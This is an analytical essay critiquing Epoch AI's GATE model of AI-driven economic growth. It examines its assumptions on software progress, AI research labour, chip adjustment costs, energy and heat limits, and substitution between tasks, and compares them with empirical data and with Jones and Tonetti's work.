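Epoch AI bases the initial software growth rate on studies that found doubling times of 16 and 9 months for image classification and 8 months for language models. It chose the longest, 16 months, reasoning that progress towards automating all tasks is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. Its range is 8 months to 2 years.

A small experiment suggests a rate not far from the default. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on up to $10^{19}$ operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold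 in six years, or 88% a year, doubling every 13 months. Leading laboratories train with tens of millions of times as much compute and keep their best methods secret, so their rate could be quite different.

Epoch AI counts better data as part of software progress, but GATE's starting research budget of 5 billion dollars covers only researchers' salaries. If most of the gains come from data that companies pay to collect, clean or generate, the true starting budget is higher. If it were 50 billion dollars, the ratio of any given later budget to the starting budget would be a tenth as large, and the resulting growth rate would be 28% lower.

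Newer evidence from OpenAI suggests a much faster pace. In November 2026, the company published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it receives any later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

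Loss depends on how much compute developers use as well as on $S$, which together make up the effective compute of the training run, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. If each OOM of effective compute lowered the loss by the same amount and the earlier pace had been 0.93 OOMs a year, the new pace would be 6.6 OOMs a year. That is hard to believe, and OpenAI's base models more likely improved unusually slowly before 2026.

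*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. A model from around March 2026 combined two years of research, and larger training runs followed quickly. On this account, much of the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and won't last. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the leading explanation. There are only about nine months of data after the break in the curve, which is too little to settle the question.

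Loss can also understate progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GATE attributes some of these gains to software progress and some to running models for longer, so a user who raised both inputs to match o3 would count part of the improvement twice.

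A sensible sensitivity test would include the 8-month end of Epoch AI's range. Even 8 months may be too slow for 2026, but the loss data alone aren't enough to estimate a replacement.

### When AI does the research

AI systems never work as researchers in GATE, because money is the only input to research. Greenblatt considered this kind of assumption fatal. In his review, which Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that GATE effectively ignores superhuman performance, in speed or quality. He couldn't tell how the model handled AI systems becoming better at research as their training grew. He also noted that it sets aside no compute for research experiments, which he thought used more compute than training AI systems or running them for useful work. The equations support his criticism about AI research labour. They also include a ceiling term that determines how returns fall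 as software nears its limits, which was another of his questions.

*GATE* explains that using total spending is simpler than tracking human and AI researchers separately. A user who believes that human researchers are the bottleneck can lower $\lambda$. The paper adds that money becomes a more relevant measure as AI replaces human labour in research. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for holding $\lambda$ constant at 0.14. The factor of 0.35 for price effects partly reflects the difficulty of hiring more researchers. If developers could buy AI research labour at a steady price, that factor would rise towards 1 and $\lambda$ towards 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, ten times the spending would raise growth by a factor of 2.5, not 1.4. GATE can't raise $\lambda$ partway through a run.

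AI already seems to help researchers noticeably. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around 2x in METR's own work and around 4x in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, and says that both reports come with strong cautions. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from a separate Anthropic report that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

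With an exponent of 0.4 on research labour, doubling researchers' productivity would raise GATE's initial software growth from 70% to 92% a year, and quadrupling it would raise growth to 122%. To match these gains through spending, the planner would need 7 and 52 times the starting research budget, respectively. A user can imitate such a productivity gain more easily by raising the initial growth rate, but the gain is then permanent and fixed from the first day.

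The larger dispute is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing many more chips or much economic growth. Potlogea and Ho say that such an explosion, as usually imagined, isn't possible in GATE. Software efficiency could technically rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. This follows from the growth law, under which a gain of just one order of magnitude in a year would, at the start of the simulation, take a research budget nearly 4,000 times world output.

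The absence of such an explosion in GATE's results is therefore no evidence against one. According to the documentation, returns above 1 lead to ever faster growth and returns below 1 to slowing progress. That rule applies when research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, as it would if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips and better algorithms let more copies run. The next table applies this assumption to GATE's software law, with the default ceiling and an exponent of 0.4 on research labour.

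| Returns to software research | Growth at the start | Growth after a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% a year | 6% a year |
| 1.25 | 70% a year | 51% a year |
| 3 | 70% a year | 120% a year |

Although the default returns are above 1, progress slows down because the ceiling term outweighs the feedback. Progress accelerates only at the high estimate. But the table leaves out the jump in research labour when AI first replaces human researchers. If AI supplied a thousand times as much labour as the 50,000 researchers Epoch AI assumes, growth would be about 16 times as fast, or 1,100% a year. A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent much of this speedup, which is why Greenblatt's complaint about experiments matters.

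The AI Futures Model, by contrast, treats AI labour as a direct input to research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a rising share of coding tasks, and eventually all of them. Research depends on combined human and AI coding labour and on compute for experiments. Software progress can therefore accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changes. Its developers' basic sensitivity analysis found that some inputs matter much more than others. The five main sliders on the model's web page control the inputs that most affect when AI arrives and how fast it then improves. A version with only eight parameters, which Kwa described in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032.

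## Limits on expanding the stock of chips

Research determines how much computing a dollar buys, but turning money into working chips also takes time. In GATE, chips cost much more when the world buys many of them at once, so a sudden rise in spending has a limited effect on the stock. At the default settings, this premium looks far too large for the expansion of 2024 and 2025. Wear and the heat limit matter much less before full automation.

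### The premium for speed

The formula for adjustment costs in *GATE* is

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a_Q H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a_Q I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

Here $I_Q$ is what the planner pays for new chips, and $I_q$ is what the same chips would cost if the stock grew very slowly. The exponent $\chi$ (4 by default) sets how steeply the premium for faster growth rises, and the timescale $a_Q$ (two years by default) sets how soon it becomes large.

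Let $x$ be the timescale multiplied by yearly additions as a share of the stock. The price per unit of new compute, relative to slow expansion, is then

$$\frac{I_Q}{I_q} = \frac{(1+x)^{\chi}-1}{\chi x}$$

Suppose the world adds as much computing capacity in a year as it already has. With a two-year timescale, $x$ is 2, and at the default exponent the price is $(3^4-1)/8$, or 10 times the slow price. The other permitted settings give very different answers:

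| Timescale | $\chi=3$ | $\chi=4$ | $\chi=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 3.75 | 6.2 |
| 2 years | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 years | 10 | 39 | 156 |

These are average prices. The last unit costs $(1+x)^{\chi-1}$ times the slow price, or 27 times in the default case. The premium also applies to replacements, so just replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs 2.3 times the slow price.

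Epoch AI illustrates the timescale with a milder example, in which $\chi$ is 2 and $a_Q$ is one year. According to the documentation, if the planner invests 100% of the value of the current stock in a year, around 70% of the investment is lost to adjustment costs. But the formula gives $(1+x)^2 = 3$, so $x$ is 0.73, which means that about 73% of the investment becomes chips and 27% is lost. The documentation's figure is probably the share kept, mislabeled as the share lost. At the default values, the loss from the same investment is 63%.

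### What extra spending buys

The next table shows how the premium weakens the effect of spending at the default settings.

| Yearly additions, as a share of the stock | Price relative to slow expansion | Increase in additions from ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 4.3-fold |
| 30% | 2.3 | 2.9-fold |
| 100% | 10 | 2.2-fold |
| 200% | 39 | 1.97-fold |
| 400% | 205 | 1.9-fold |

Once additions exceed about 175% of the stock of chips, a tenfold increase in spending less than doubles the additions. As expansion gets faster, the factor by which that tenfold increase multiplies additions approaches $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8.

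A default run starts in the steep part of this curve. With spending of 200 billion dollars a year and a stock of $10^{28}$ operations a year, additions are 128% of the stock. If a lower discount rate led the planner to spend 50% more on chips then, it would get only 15% more of them. The same limit weakens the effect of every other input that works through investment.

The damping fades, however, because the premium depends on additions relative to the stock. A stock ten times as large can grow by ten times as many chips at the same unit price. Suppose that spending only covers replacements at first, then rises tenfold and stays there, while chips don't improve:

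| Years after the rise | Stock with default adjustment costs | Stock without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 5 | 4.5 times | 8.5 times |
| 10 | 7.4 times | 9.7 times |

After five years, the tenfold budget has added 0.65 OOMs of compute, which equals about eight months of growth at the middle rate of 0.93 OOMs a year. A short burst of spending therefore changes the date of full automation only slightly, but a lasting increase eventually has most of its effect.

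The adjustment-cost settings can matter more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending at the largest cloud companies has recently grown 70% a year. Suppose that spending on chips grows at that rate and that chips improve by GATE's initial 27.5% a year. The stock of chips eventually grows 2.2-fold a year whatever the adjustment costs are, but it ends up about 80 times as large with the lowest exponent and timescale as with the highest. That difference is 1.9 OOMs, or more than three years of growth in effective compute if algorithms improve by 70% a year.

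This is an upper estimate, because the stock takes years to settle and the planner could change its budget in response. It is still much larger than the direct effect of the returns to research, but Epoch AI doesn't list adjustment costs among the most important inputs.

### Where the defaults come from

To support this timescale, Epoch AI cites a 2021 study by John VerWey of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. The factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Epoch AI rounds this to two years and allows for half or double that.

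There is no comparable evidence for the exponent. Epoch AI uses 2 for ordinary capital and argues that chips need a higher value because their supply chain depends on specialised machines and materials. That is a good reason to go above 2, but not to choose 4 over 3. An exponent of 3 would cut the premium in the first table from 10 to 4.3.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. Golub asked for a clearer rationale for the formulas, especially the one for capital adjustment costs, but accepted that this kind of macroeconomic modelling has to start somewhere. On this view, the formula is useful because it gives people something specific to debate.

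### A test against the recent build-out

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so additions were about 200% of the opening stock. At GATE's starting price of $10^{18}$ operations a year per dollar, the slow price of those additions is about 420 billion dollars. With the default premium of 39, they would cost 16 trillion dollars. If the premium is recalculated continuously as the stock grows, they would still cost about 5 trillion, compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year spent on the real build-out.

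Nvidia's sales allow a similar check. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's compute revenue as 38.9 billion dollars in fiscal year 2024 and 102.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. These fiscal years roughly match calendar years 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips rose by about $3.0\times10^{21}$ operations a second over those two years. GATE's formula gives only 38% of that increase when applied to the same spending and each year's opening stock.

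One likely reason is that GATE counts the premium for fast expansion twice. Its starting price comes from what buyers paid for an H100 during a boom, so it already includes any such premium. The formula treats this as the price under slow expansion and adds another premium.

GATE's low starting stock makes the problem worse. It is $10^{28}$ operations a year, equal to about 320,000 H100s, while the 2025 figures imply nearly 7 million at the start of that year. Epoch AI chose the figure with training in mind, but the adjustment-cost formula also uses it as the industry's size. Raising it to $10^{29}$, the top of the permitted range, quadruples the number of chips that 200 billion dollars buys in the first year.

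In the first year of a default GATE run, even 22 trillion dollars, a fifth of world output, buys the equivalent of only 1.7 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That was twice as many as in the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

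Chip makers can sometimes increase AI chip production faster by switching existing production lines than by building new factories. Once AI chips take up most of the suitable lines, there is little capacity left to switch. A two-year timescale may therefore be too long for the mid-2020s and about right later, but GATE keeps it constant throughout a run.

None of this shows that ten times the spending would have bought ten times the chips. Average prices can stay moderate while buyers wait in line, and extra money then mostly changes who gets the chips. There are signs of scarcity. Epoch AI reports that hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and that the growth of quarterly additions slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT, though, and was unlikely to last. The evidence is therefore stronger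 against the size of the premium than against the damping.

A user who wants GATE to match the build-out could set the exponent to 3 and the timescale to one year, and raise the starting stock to $10^{29}$. The premium for additions of 200% of the stock would then fall from 39 to 4.3, which is still high.

GATE also leaves out the time needed to install chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips come online one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. Unlike the premium, a constant delay would shift the automation dates by no more than a few months.

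### How long chips last

In GATE, 30% of chips wear out each year, so about a third of any batch remains after three years. Epoch AI bases this rate on the Titan supercomputer, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics chips. Titan's chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies a rate of 36% a year, higher than GATE's 30%. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years.

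One machine from the 2010s is weak evidence for modern data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database doesn't subtract retired chips. Its documentation calls chip lifetimes controversial but says many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

*GATE* also justifies the high rate by obsolescence, which is harder to defend. An old chip still performs as many operations after a better one comes out, and GATE already counts the better chip's advantage through hardware efficiency. Obsolescence reduces the stock only if owners switch off working chips, for example to free up electricity for more efficient ones.

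The rate of wear matters little while the stock of chips is growing fast. In the example where spending grows 70% a year, halving the rate to 15% makes the stock 1.5 times as large, a gain of 0.18 orders of magnitude, or about four months of growth. If spending and chip efficiency stayed constant, the same change would eventually triple the stock, because fewer chips would need replacing and each replacement would carry a smaller premium.

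### The heat limit before full automation

Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. GATE therefore reduces the raw stock $Q$ to a usable amount:

$$\tilde{Q} = \left(\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{Q_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

The default limit, $Q_{\max}$, is $2\times10^{38}$ operations a year. A stock of that size would deliver only half that many operations, and no stock could deliver more than the limit. Epoch AI calculated the limit by multiplying 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year by the 4-bit estimate of chip efficiency it also used for the hardware ceiling.

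A stock of chips 1/20,000 the size of the limit could complete the default training run for full automation, $10^{34}$ eFLOP, in a year, even if algorithms never improved. Heat would reduce the usable part of that stock by 0.005%.

The limit starts to bind when the final training run would take more than a year at full capacity. With full use of longer running, this happens when

$$T > 10^{2.5}\; S\; Q_{\max}$$

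where $S$ is the improvement in algorithms since early 2025. The table gives the lowest $T$ that meets this condition.

| Improvement in algorithms | Default limit, $2\times10^{38}$ | Lowest limit, $8.6\times10^{34}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{40.8}$ | $10^{37.4}$ |
| 50-fold | $10^{42.5}$ | $10^{39.1}$ |
| 100-fold | $10^{42.8}$ | $10^{39.4}$ |
| 10,000-fold | $10^{44.8}$ | $10^{41.4}$ |

At the default limit, heat can therefore noticeably delay full automation only if $T$ is near $10^{41}$, the top of its range, and algorithms barely improve. At the lowest limit, heat delays full automation if $T$ is above $10^{39.4}$, even with a 100-fold improvement in algorithms.

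The default limit is probably too high because it relies on the 4-bit estimate. The 16-bit estimate lowers it about 16-fold, to roughly $10^{37}$. With a 100-fold improvement in algorithms, the limit would still not bind anywhere in the permitted range of $T$.

A low limit could restrict the use of AI before it restricts training. The hardest task needs $10^{29}$ eFLOP a year per AI worker when AI first becomes able to do it. At the lowest limit, and with algorithms 100 times as good, all the world's chips could run only about 86 million such workers. This would hold back output without directly changing the automation dates.

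### Electricity is the nearer limit

The default heat limit assumes computing can use up to $5\times10^{22}$ joules a year, about 100 times the world's current energy use. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other overheads. That is 0.2% of world energy use.

These figures roughly indicate how much electricity full automation would need. At the default $T$ and with algorithms 100 times as good, the training run would take $10^{32}$ physical operations. Completing it in a year would require 3.2 billion H100-equivalents running at full speed, which would draw about 4,800 gigawatts at 2025 energy efficiency.

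Efficiency is improving, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their power needs every 13 months, which implies that performance per watt rose by about a third a year. At that rate, efficiency would rise tenfold over eight years, reducing the power requirement to about 480 gigawatts, 16 times the 2025 figure.

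To get there in eight years, AI's power supply would have to grow 41% a year. Recent growth at the largest sites has been much faster. The record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But supplying a few record-breaking sites is easier than adding 450 gigawatts worldwide. Electricity isn't an obvious barrier at the default $T$, provided that most of the recent growth continues.

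If $T$ is $10^{41}$, however, a one-year training run would need about 150,000 gigawatts, more than nine times the world's present energy use, even with algorithms at their default ceiling and chips ten times as energy-efficient as in 2025. GATE's default heat limit would hardly affect this run, so a simulation could complete it with no indication of a problem.

Users can't fix this by lowering the heat limit. If all the energy the world uses today went to chips ten times as efficient as those of 2025, they could perform about $3\times10^{33}$ operations a year. The lowest limit the sandbox permits is 26 times higher.

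*GATE* acknowledges that electricity and advanced chip manufacturing could restrict growth in ways that its adjustment costs don't fully capture, and suggests modelling them explicitly in future versions. Raising the exponent or timescale of the adjustment costs is a poor substitute, because it makes fast growth more expensive but still lets the stock reach any size if the planner expands slowly enough. A fixed supply of electricity would cap the stock no matter how slowly it grew.

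## Substitution between tasks and movement of workers

The inputs covered so far determine how soon AI can do a given share of tasks. The substitution parameter $\rho$ and whether the people AI replaces can move to other work largely determine how much the economy gains at that share. Neither of these two inputs appears in the automation function, so they affect growth directly but can change the automation dates only through investment.

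### Bottlenecks in a bakery and in GATE

Suppose a bakery has ten bakers and ten drivers, and sells only bread that it bakes and delivers itself. The owner buys machines that can bake any amount of bread. If the bakers leave, the ten drivers still deliver as many loaves as before, so sales don't rise. If the bakers become drivers, sales double. In both cases, delivery limits the business. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described how slowly improving services hold back growth in the whole economy.

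Most businesses have some flexibility. With bread so cheap, the bakery could send larger orders on each trip, so extra baking partly makes up for scarce delivery. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures this flexibility as the percentage by which the ratio of two tasks changes when their relative price changes by 1%. In GATE it equals $1/(1-\rho)$. The default $\rho$ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of 0.61, and the ends of the permitted range, −0.2 and −5, give 0.83 and 0.17. The bakery with no flexibility has an elasticity of 0.

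GATE allows only elasticities below 1, which means that unlimited labour on some tasks can't raise output without limit. To find the ceiling, suppose that human labour $L$ starts out spread evenly over all tasks and that AI then supplies unlimited labour on a share $f$ of them. Because $\rho$ is negative, those tasks drop out of the sum that defines effective labour, and only the human tasks remain. If the displaced workers move, each remaining task has $L/(1-f)$ workers, so

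$$E_{\max} = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = L\,(1-f)^{1/\rho-1}.$$

If workers can't move, each remaining task keeps its original labour, and the ceiling is $L\,(1-f)^{1/\rho}$. The next table applies both formulas to an economy where AI can do half of all tasks. The output columns hold capital fixed.

| $\rho$ | Elasticity | Effective labour, workers move | Effective labour, workers can't move | Output, workers move | Output, workers can't move |
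|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 64 times | 32 times | 15 times | 9.5 times |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| −5 | 0.17 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 1.09 times |

Capital wouldn't stay fixed for long. If it grew in proportion to output, output would eventually rise by the same factor as effective labour. At the default, output would rise 5.8-fold, compared with 3.1-fold if capital stayed fixed.

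The multiples compare each economy with one that has no automation. A GATE run starts with 10% of tasks already automatable, so effective labour rises at most 4.4-fold between the start of a default run and half automation. The ceilings also assume that AI workers cost nothing to run, which is far from true for the hardest tasks.

In its documentation, Epoch AI gives an example in which $\rho$ is −0.5 and labour is unlimited on a third of tasks, and concludes that output would rise 2.25-fold. However, that figure is the most that effective labour, rather than output, could rise if workers can't move between tasks. With capital fixed, output would rise 1.7-fold. Under the default setting, in which workers do move, effective labour would rise 3.4-fold and output 2.2-fold.

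### How freely workers move

By default, workers in GATE switch instantly and at no cost from tasks that AI can do to tasks that it can't. An optional setting instead assumes that each worker has the skills for only one task and can never switch. *GATE* presents the two settings as extremes and acknowledges that the default may make the economic effects of AI arrive too fast. It also cites research on large economic shocks, which typically finds that workers face substantial obstacles to moving between sectors, occupations and regions.

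Worker movement raises the ceiling on effective labour by a factor of $1/(1-f)$, whatever the value of $\rho$. The factor is 2 when AI can do half of all tasks and 10 when it can do 90%. At 90%, nine out of ten workers must have left their original task and become as good as anyone else at one of the remaining tasks. The default setting is therefore more plausible early in a run than late.

GATE has no intermediate setting, but the formula is easy to extend. If a share $m$ of the displaced workers find work on the remaining tasks, the ceiling is

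$$L\,(1-f)^{1/\rho}\left(1+\frac{m f}{1-f}\right).$$

If half of tasks are automated and half of the displaced workers move to other tasks, effective labour can rise 4.4-fold at the default $\rho$. This is exactly midway between the increases when none of the displaced workers move and when all of them do, so a user who has run both of those settings can roughly estimate the cases in between.

### Growth at a given share of automation

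Potlogea and Ho reported in June 2025 that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back for longer, but found that even much stronger bottlenecks typically don't prevent a large acceleration. They don't specify which values of $\rho$ they tried. For the calculation, they refer readers to the technical paper's appendix justifying the default and the range from −5 to −0.2.

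The formulas help explain this result. At the default FLOP gap and the middle growth rate of 0.93 OOMs a year, the automatable share rises by about 14 percentage points a year. Suppose that it goes from 30% to 44% in one year, with fixed capital and unlimited AI labour on every automatable task. Output then grows as follows:

| $\rho$ | Elasticity | Growth if workers move | Growth if workers can't move |
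|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 139% | 107% |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 45% | 25% |
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 23% | 6% |
| −5 | 0.17 | 19% | 3% |

These figures don't come from simulations. In a GATE run, AI labour is scarce at first on newly automatable tasks, which lowers growth, while new capital raises growth.

If workers can move between tasks, growth is still 19% under the strongest permitted bottleneck. With no substitution, as in the inflexible bakery, it would be 16%, because AI has taken over a fifth of the tasks people were doing and everyone can concentrate on the rest. If workers can't move, a $\rho$ of −5 removes nearly all the growth.

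So growth can still be fast with either strong bottlenecks or immobile workers, but not with both. Potlogea and Ho report no run with this combination. In one run, they stopped workers from moving and included two other frictions, and growth was still 12% with 40% of tasks automated. But the settings they list for that run don't include a change in $\rho$.

### Stronger bottlenecks and the incentive to invest

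If the planner always invests the same share of output, stronger bottlenecks delay automation because there is less output to invest. When half of tasks are automated and workers can move freely between tasks, the output ceiling is 8.7 times as high with a $\rho$ of −0.2 as with −5. Spending on chips would differ by the same factor, so the number of chips bought would differ by at most 0.94 orders of magnitude, or about a year of growth at the middle rate. Adjustment costs would reduce this difference.

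But the planner can change the share, and the incentives conflict. Suppose that AI can supply 1,000 times the original labour on each task it can do, and that workers move freely. Once AI can do everything, effective labour is 1,000 times its original level whatever $\rho$ is. The path there is very different:

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour at $\rho=-0.65$ | Effective labour at $\rho=-5$ |
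|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 195 times | 16 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

Automating the last tenth of tasks raises effective labour about fivefold at the default substitution parameter and 63-fold at −5. Strong bottlenecks therefore delay most of the gain from automation. The planner has reason to invest less early on, because it discounts the future and the household is poorer in the meantime. Once only a few tasks remain, it has reason to speed up investment.

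Strong bottlenecks also reduce the output lost when compute is moved from running AI to training it. If an economy already has far more AI workers than it needs on the tasks AI can do, removing some of them hardly lowers output. The additional training compute brings full automation closer.

Epoch AI hasn't published automation dates for different values of $\rho$, so the net effect is uncertain. The loss of output probably matters more at first, when the reward is furthest away, so stronger bottlenecks would probably delay automation. A sandbox user could check this by comparing the investment curves of two runs, though extreme values of $\rho$ make solver errors more likely.

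### Where the default comes from

Epoch AI takes a range of elasticities, 0.45 to 0.87, from a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues. It converts both ends into values of $\rho$, −1.22 and −0.15, and averages them. The average is −0.69 rather than the −0.65 GATE uses, but the difference hardly matters. Averaging the elasticities before converting them would have a larger effect. It would give a $\rho$ of −0.52, which at half automation with free movement raises the ceiling on effective labour from 5.8 to 7.7 times its original level. The ceiling would be 3.5 times the original level at the low end of the review's range and 207 times at the high end.

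A bigger problem is that the review covers substitution between capital and labour, whereas $\rho$ describes substitution between tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) relates the two using a model in which machines or people can do each task, and output depends on all the tasks together. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that machines already do, and also use them for tasks that people used to do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, so they are an upper bound on substitution between tasks.

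This suggests that GATE's default bottleneck is too weak. GATE already represents the handover of tasks through the automatable share, but Epoch AI took $\rho$ from estimates that also include some handover, so it counts part of the handover twice. The estimates it chose are for the long run, when firms have had the most time to hand tasks over.

GATE is also internally inconsistent. Epoch AI uses evidence that capital and labour are hard to substitute to describe substitution between tasks, but the model's output equation fixes the elasticity of substitution between effective labour and ordinary capital at 1. *GATE* mentions stronger complementarity between labour and capital as a possible addition, and notes that it could make bottlenecks more severe.

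Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of −2.33. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two other studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. If all of these are upper bounds, 0.3 is a plausible value for tasks, but so are 0.2 and 0.4.

Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. In US private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Falling prices have outweighed growing quantities, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1. This supports restricting $\rho$ to negative values in GATE, but it can't distinguish an elasticity of 0.3 from one of 0.6.

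Nobody in this debate has directly estimated substitution between tasks across the economy, and *GATE* lists it among the parameters with very little evidence behind them. Until there is more evidence, a sensitivity test should treat −2.33 as an ordinary value, not a pessimistic extreme.

### The case for weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's point that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

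In GATE's formula, the share of tasks AI must be able to do before effective labour can rise tenfold depends on whether workers can move between tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the share is 99.5% if workers can't move and 80% if they move freely. At GATE's default elasticity, the shares are 78% and 60% respectively.

The same difference affects Jones and Tonetti's most striking example. They suppose that AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and find that GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Such work earns about half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. The closest case in GATE is unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks, with capital fixed. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 21% if displaced workers can't move, close to Jones and Tonetti's result, and 90% if they can. If workers can move and the elasticity is set to GATE's default, output rises 214%.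 The gain in Jones and Tonetti's example is small largely because they assume that displaced office workers produce nothing in other jobs.

Jones and Tonetti drop this assumption when they simulate growth over time. Displaced workers then concentrate on the remaining tasks, as in GATE's default setting, and machines also help produce new ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both cases use an elasticity of 0.3, so the elasticity can't explain the difference.

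The pace of automation also explains much of the difference from GATE. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 72% of tasks in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means that about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks went to machines each year. When GATE's automatable share rises from 30% to 44% in a year, 20% of the remaining tasks do. The next table applies GATE's formula to both rates, with free movement, fixed capital and unlimited machine labour:

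| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth at an elasticity of 0.61 | Growth at an elasticity of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 45% | 23% |

Halving the elasticity roughly halves growth, while the faster pace raises it about fifteenfold. The comparison is rough because Jones and Tonetti count every kind of machine, not only computers, and estimated the automated shares by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they call a "heroic measurement". But the error would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion.

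Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. The table suggests that how fast AI removes those bottlenecks matters more. An economist could accept GATE's default $\rho$ and still expect ordinary growth if machines take over tasks no faster than in the past.

Jones and Tonetti's history of US growth is consistent with this. They calculate that productivity in private business would have grown 87% less by 2023 if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Better machines add much more to growth when they keep taking over new tasks.

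### One elasticity for every pair of tasks

GATE uses the same constant elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell complained that this requires a single number for how well trimming hedges substitutes for driving buses. He argued that a podcast and its transcript are substitutes for some people, while washing hair and cutting it are complements. Fradkin replied that macroeconomists routinely make this kind of simplification, but agreed that it matters here.

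Golub considers the fixed $\rho$ a significant limitation. AI that starts out doing routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but it may later replace or supervise them. He warns that many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if $\rho$ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. This objection is more serious than a dispute over whether $\rho$ should be −0.65 or −2.33, because choosing a different fixed value would not resolve it.

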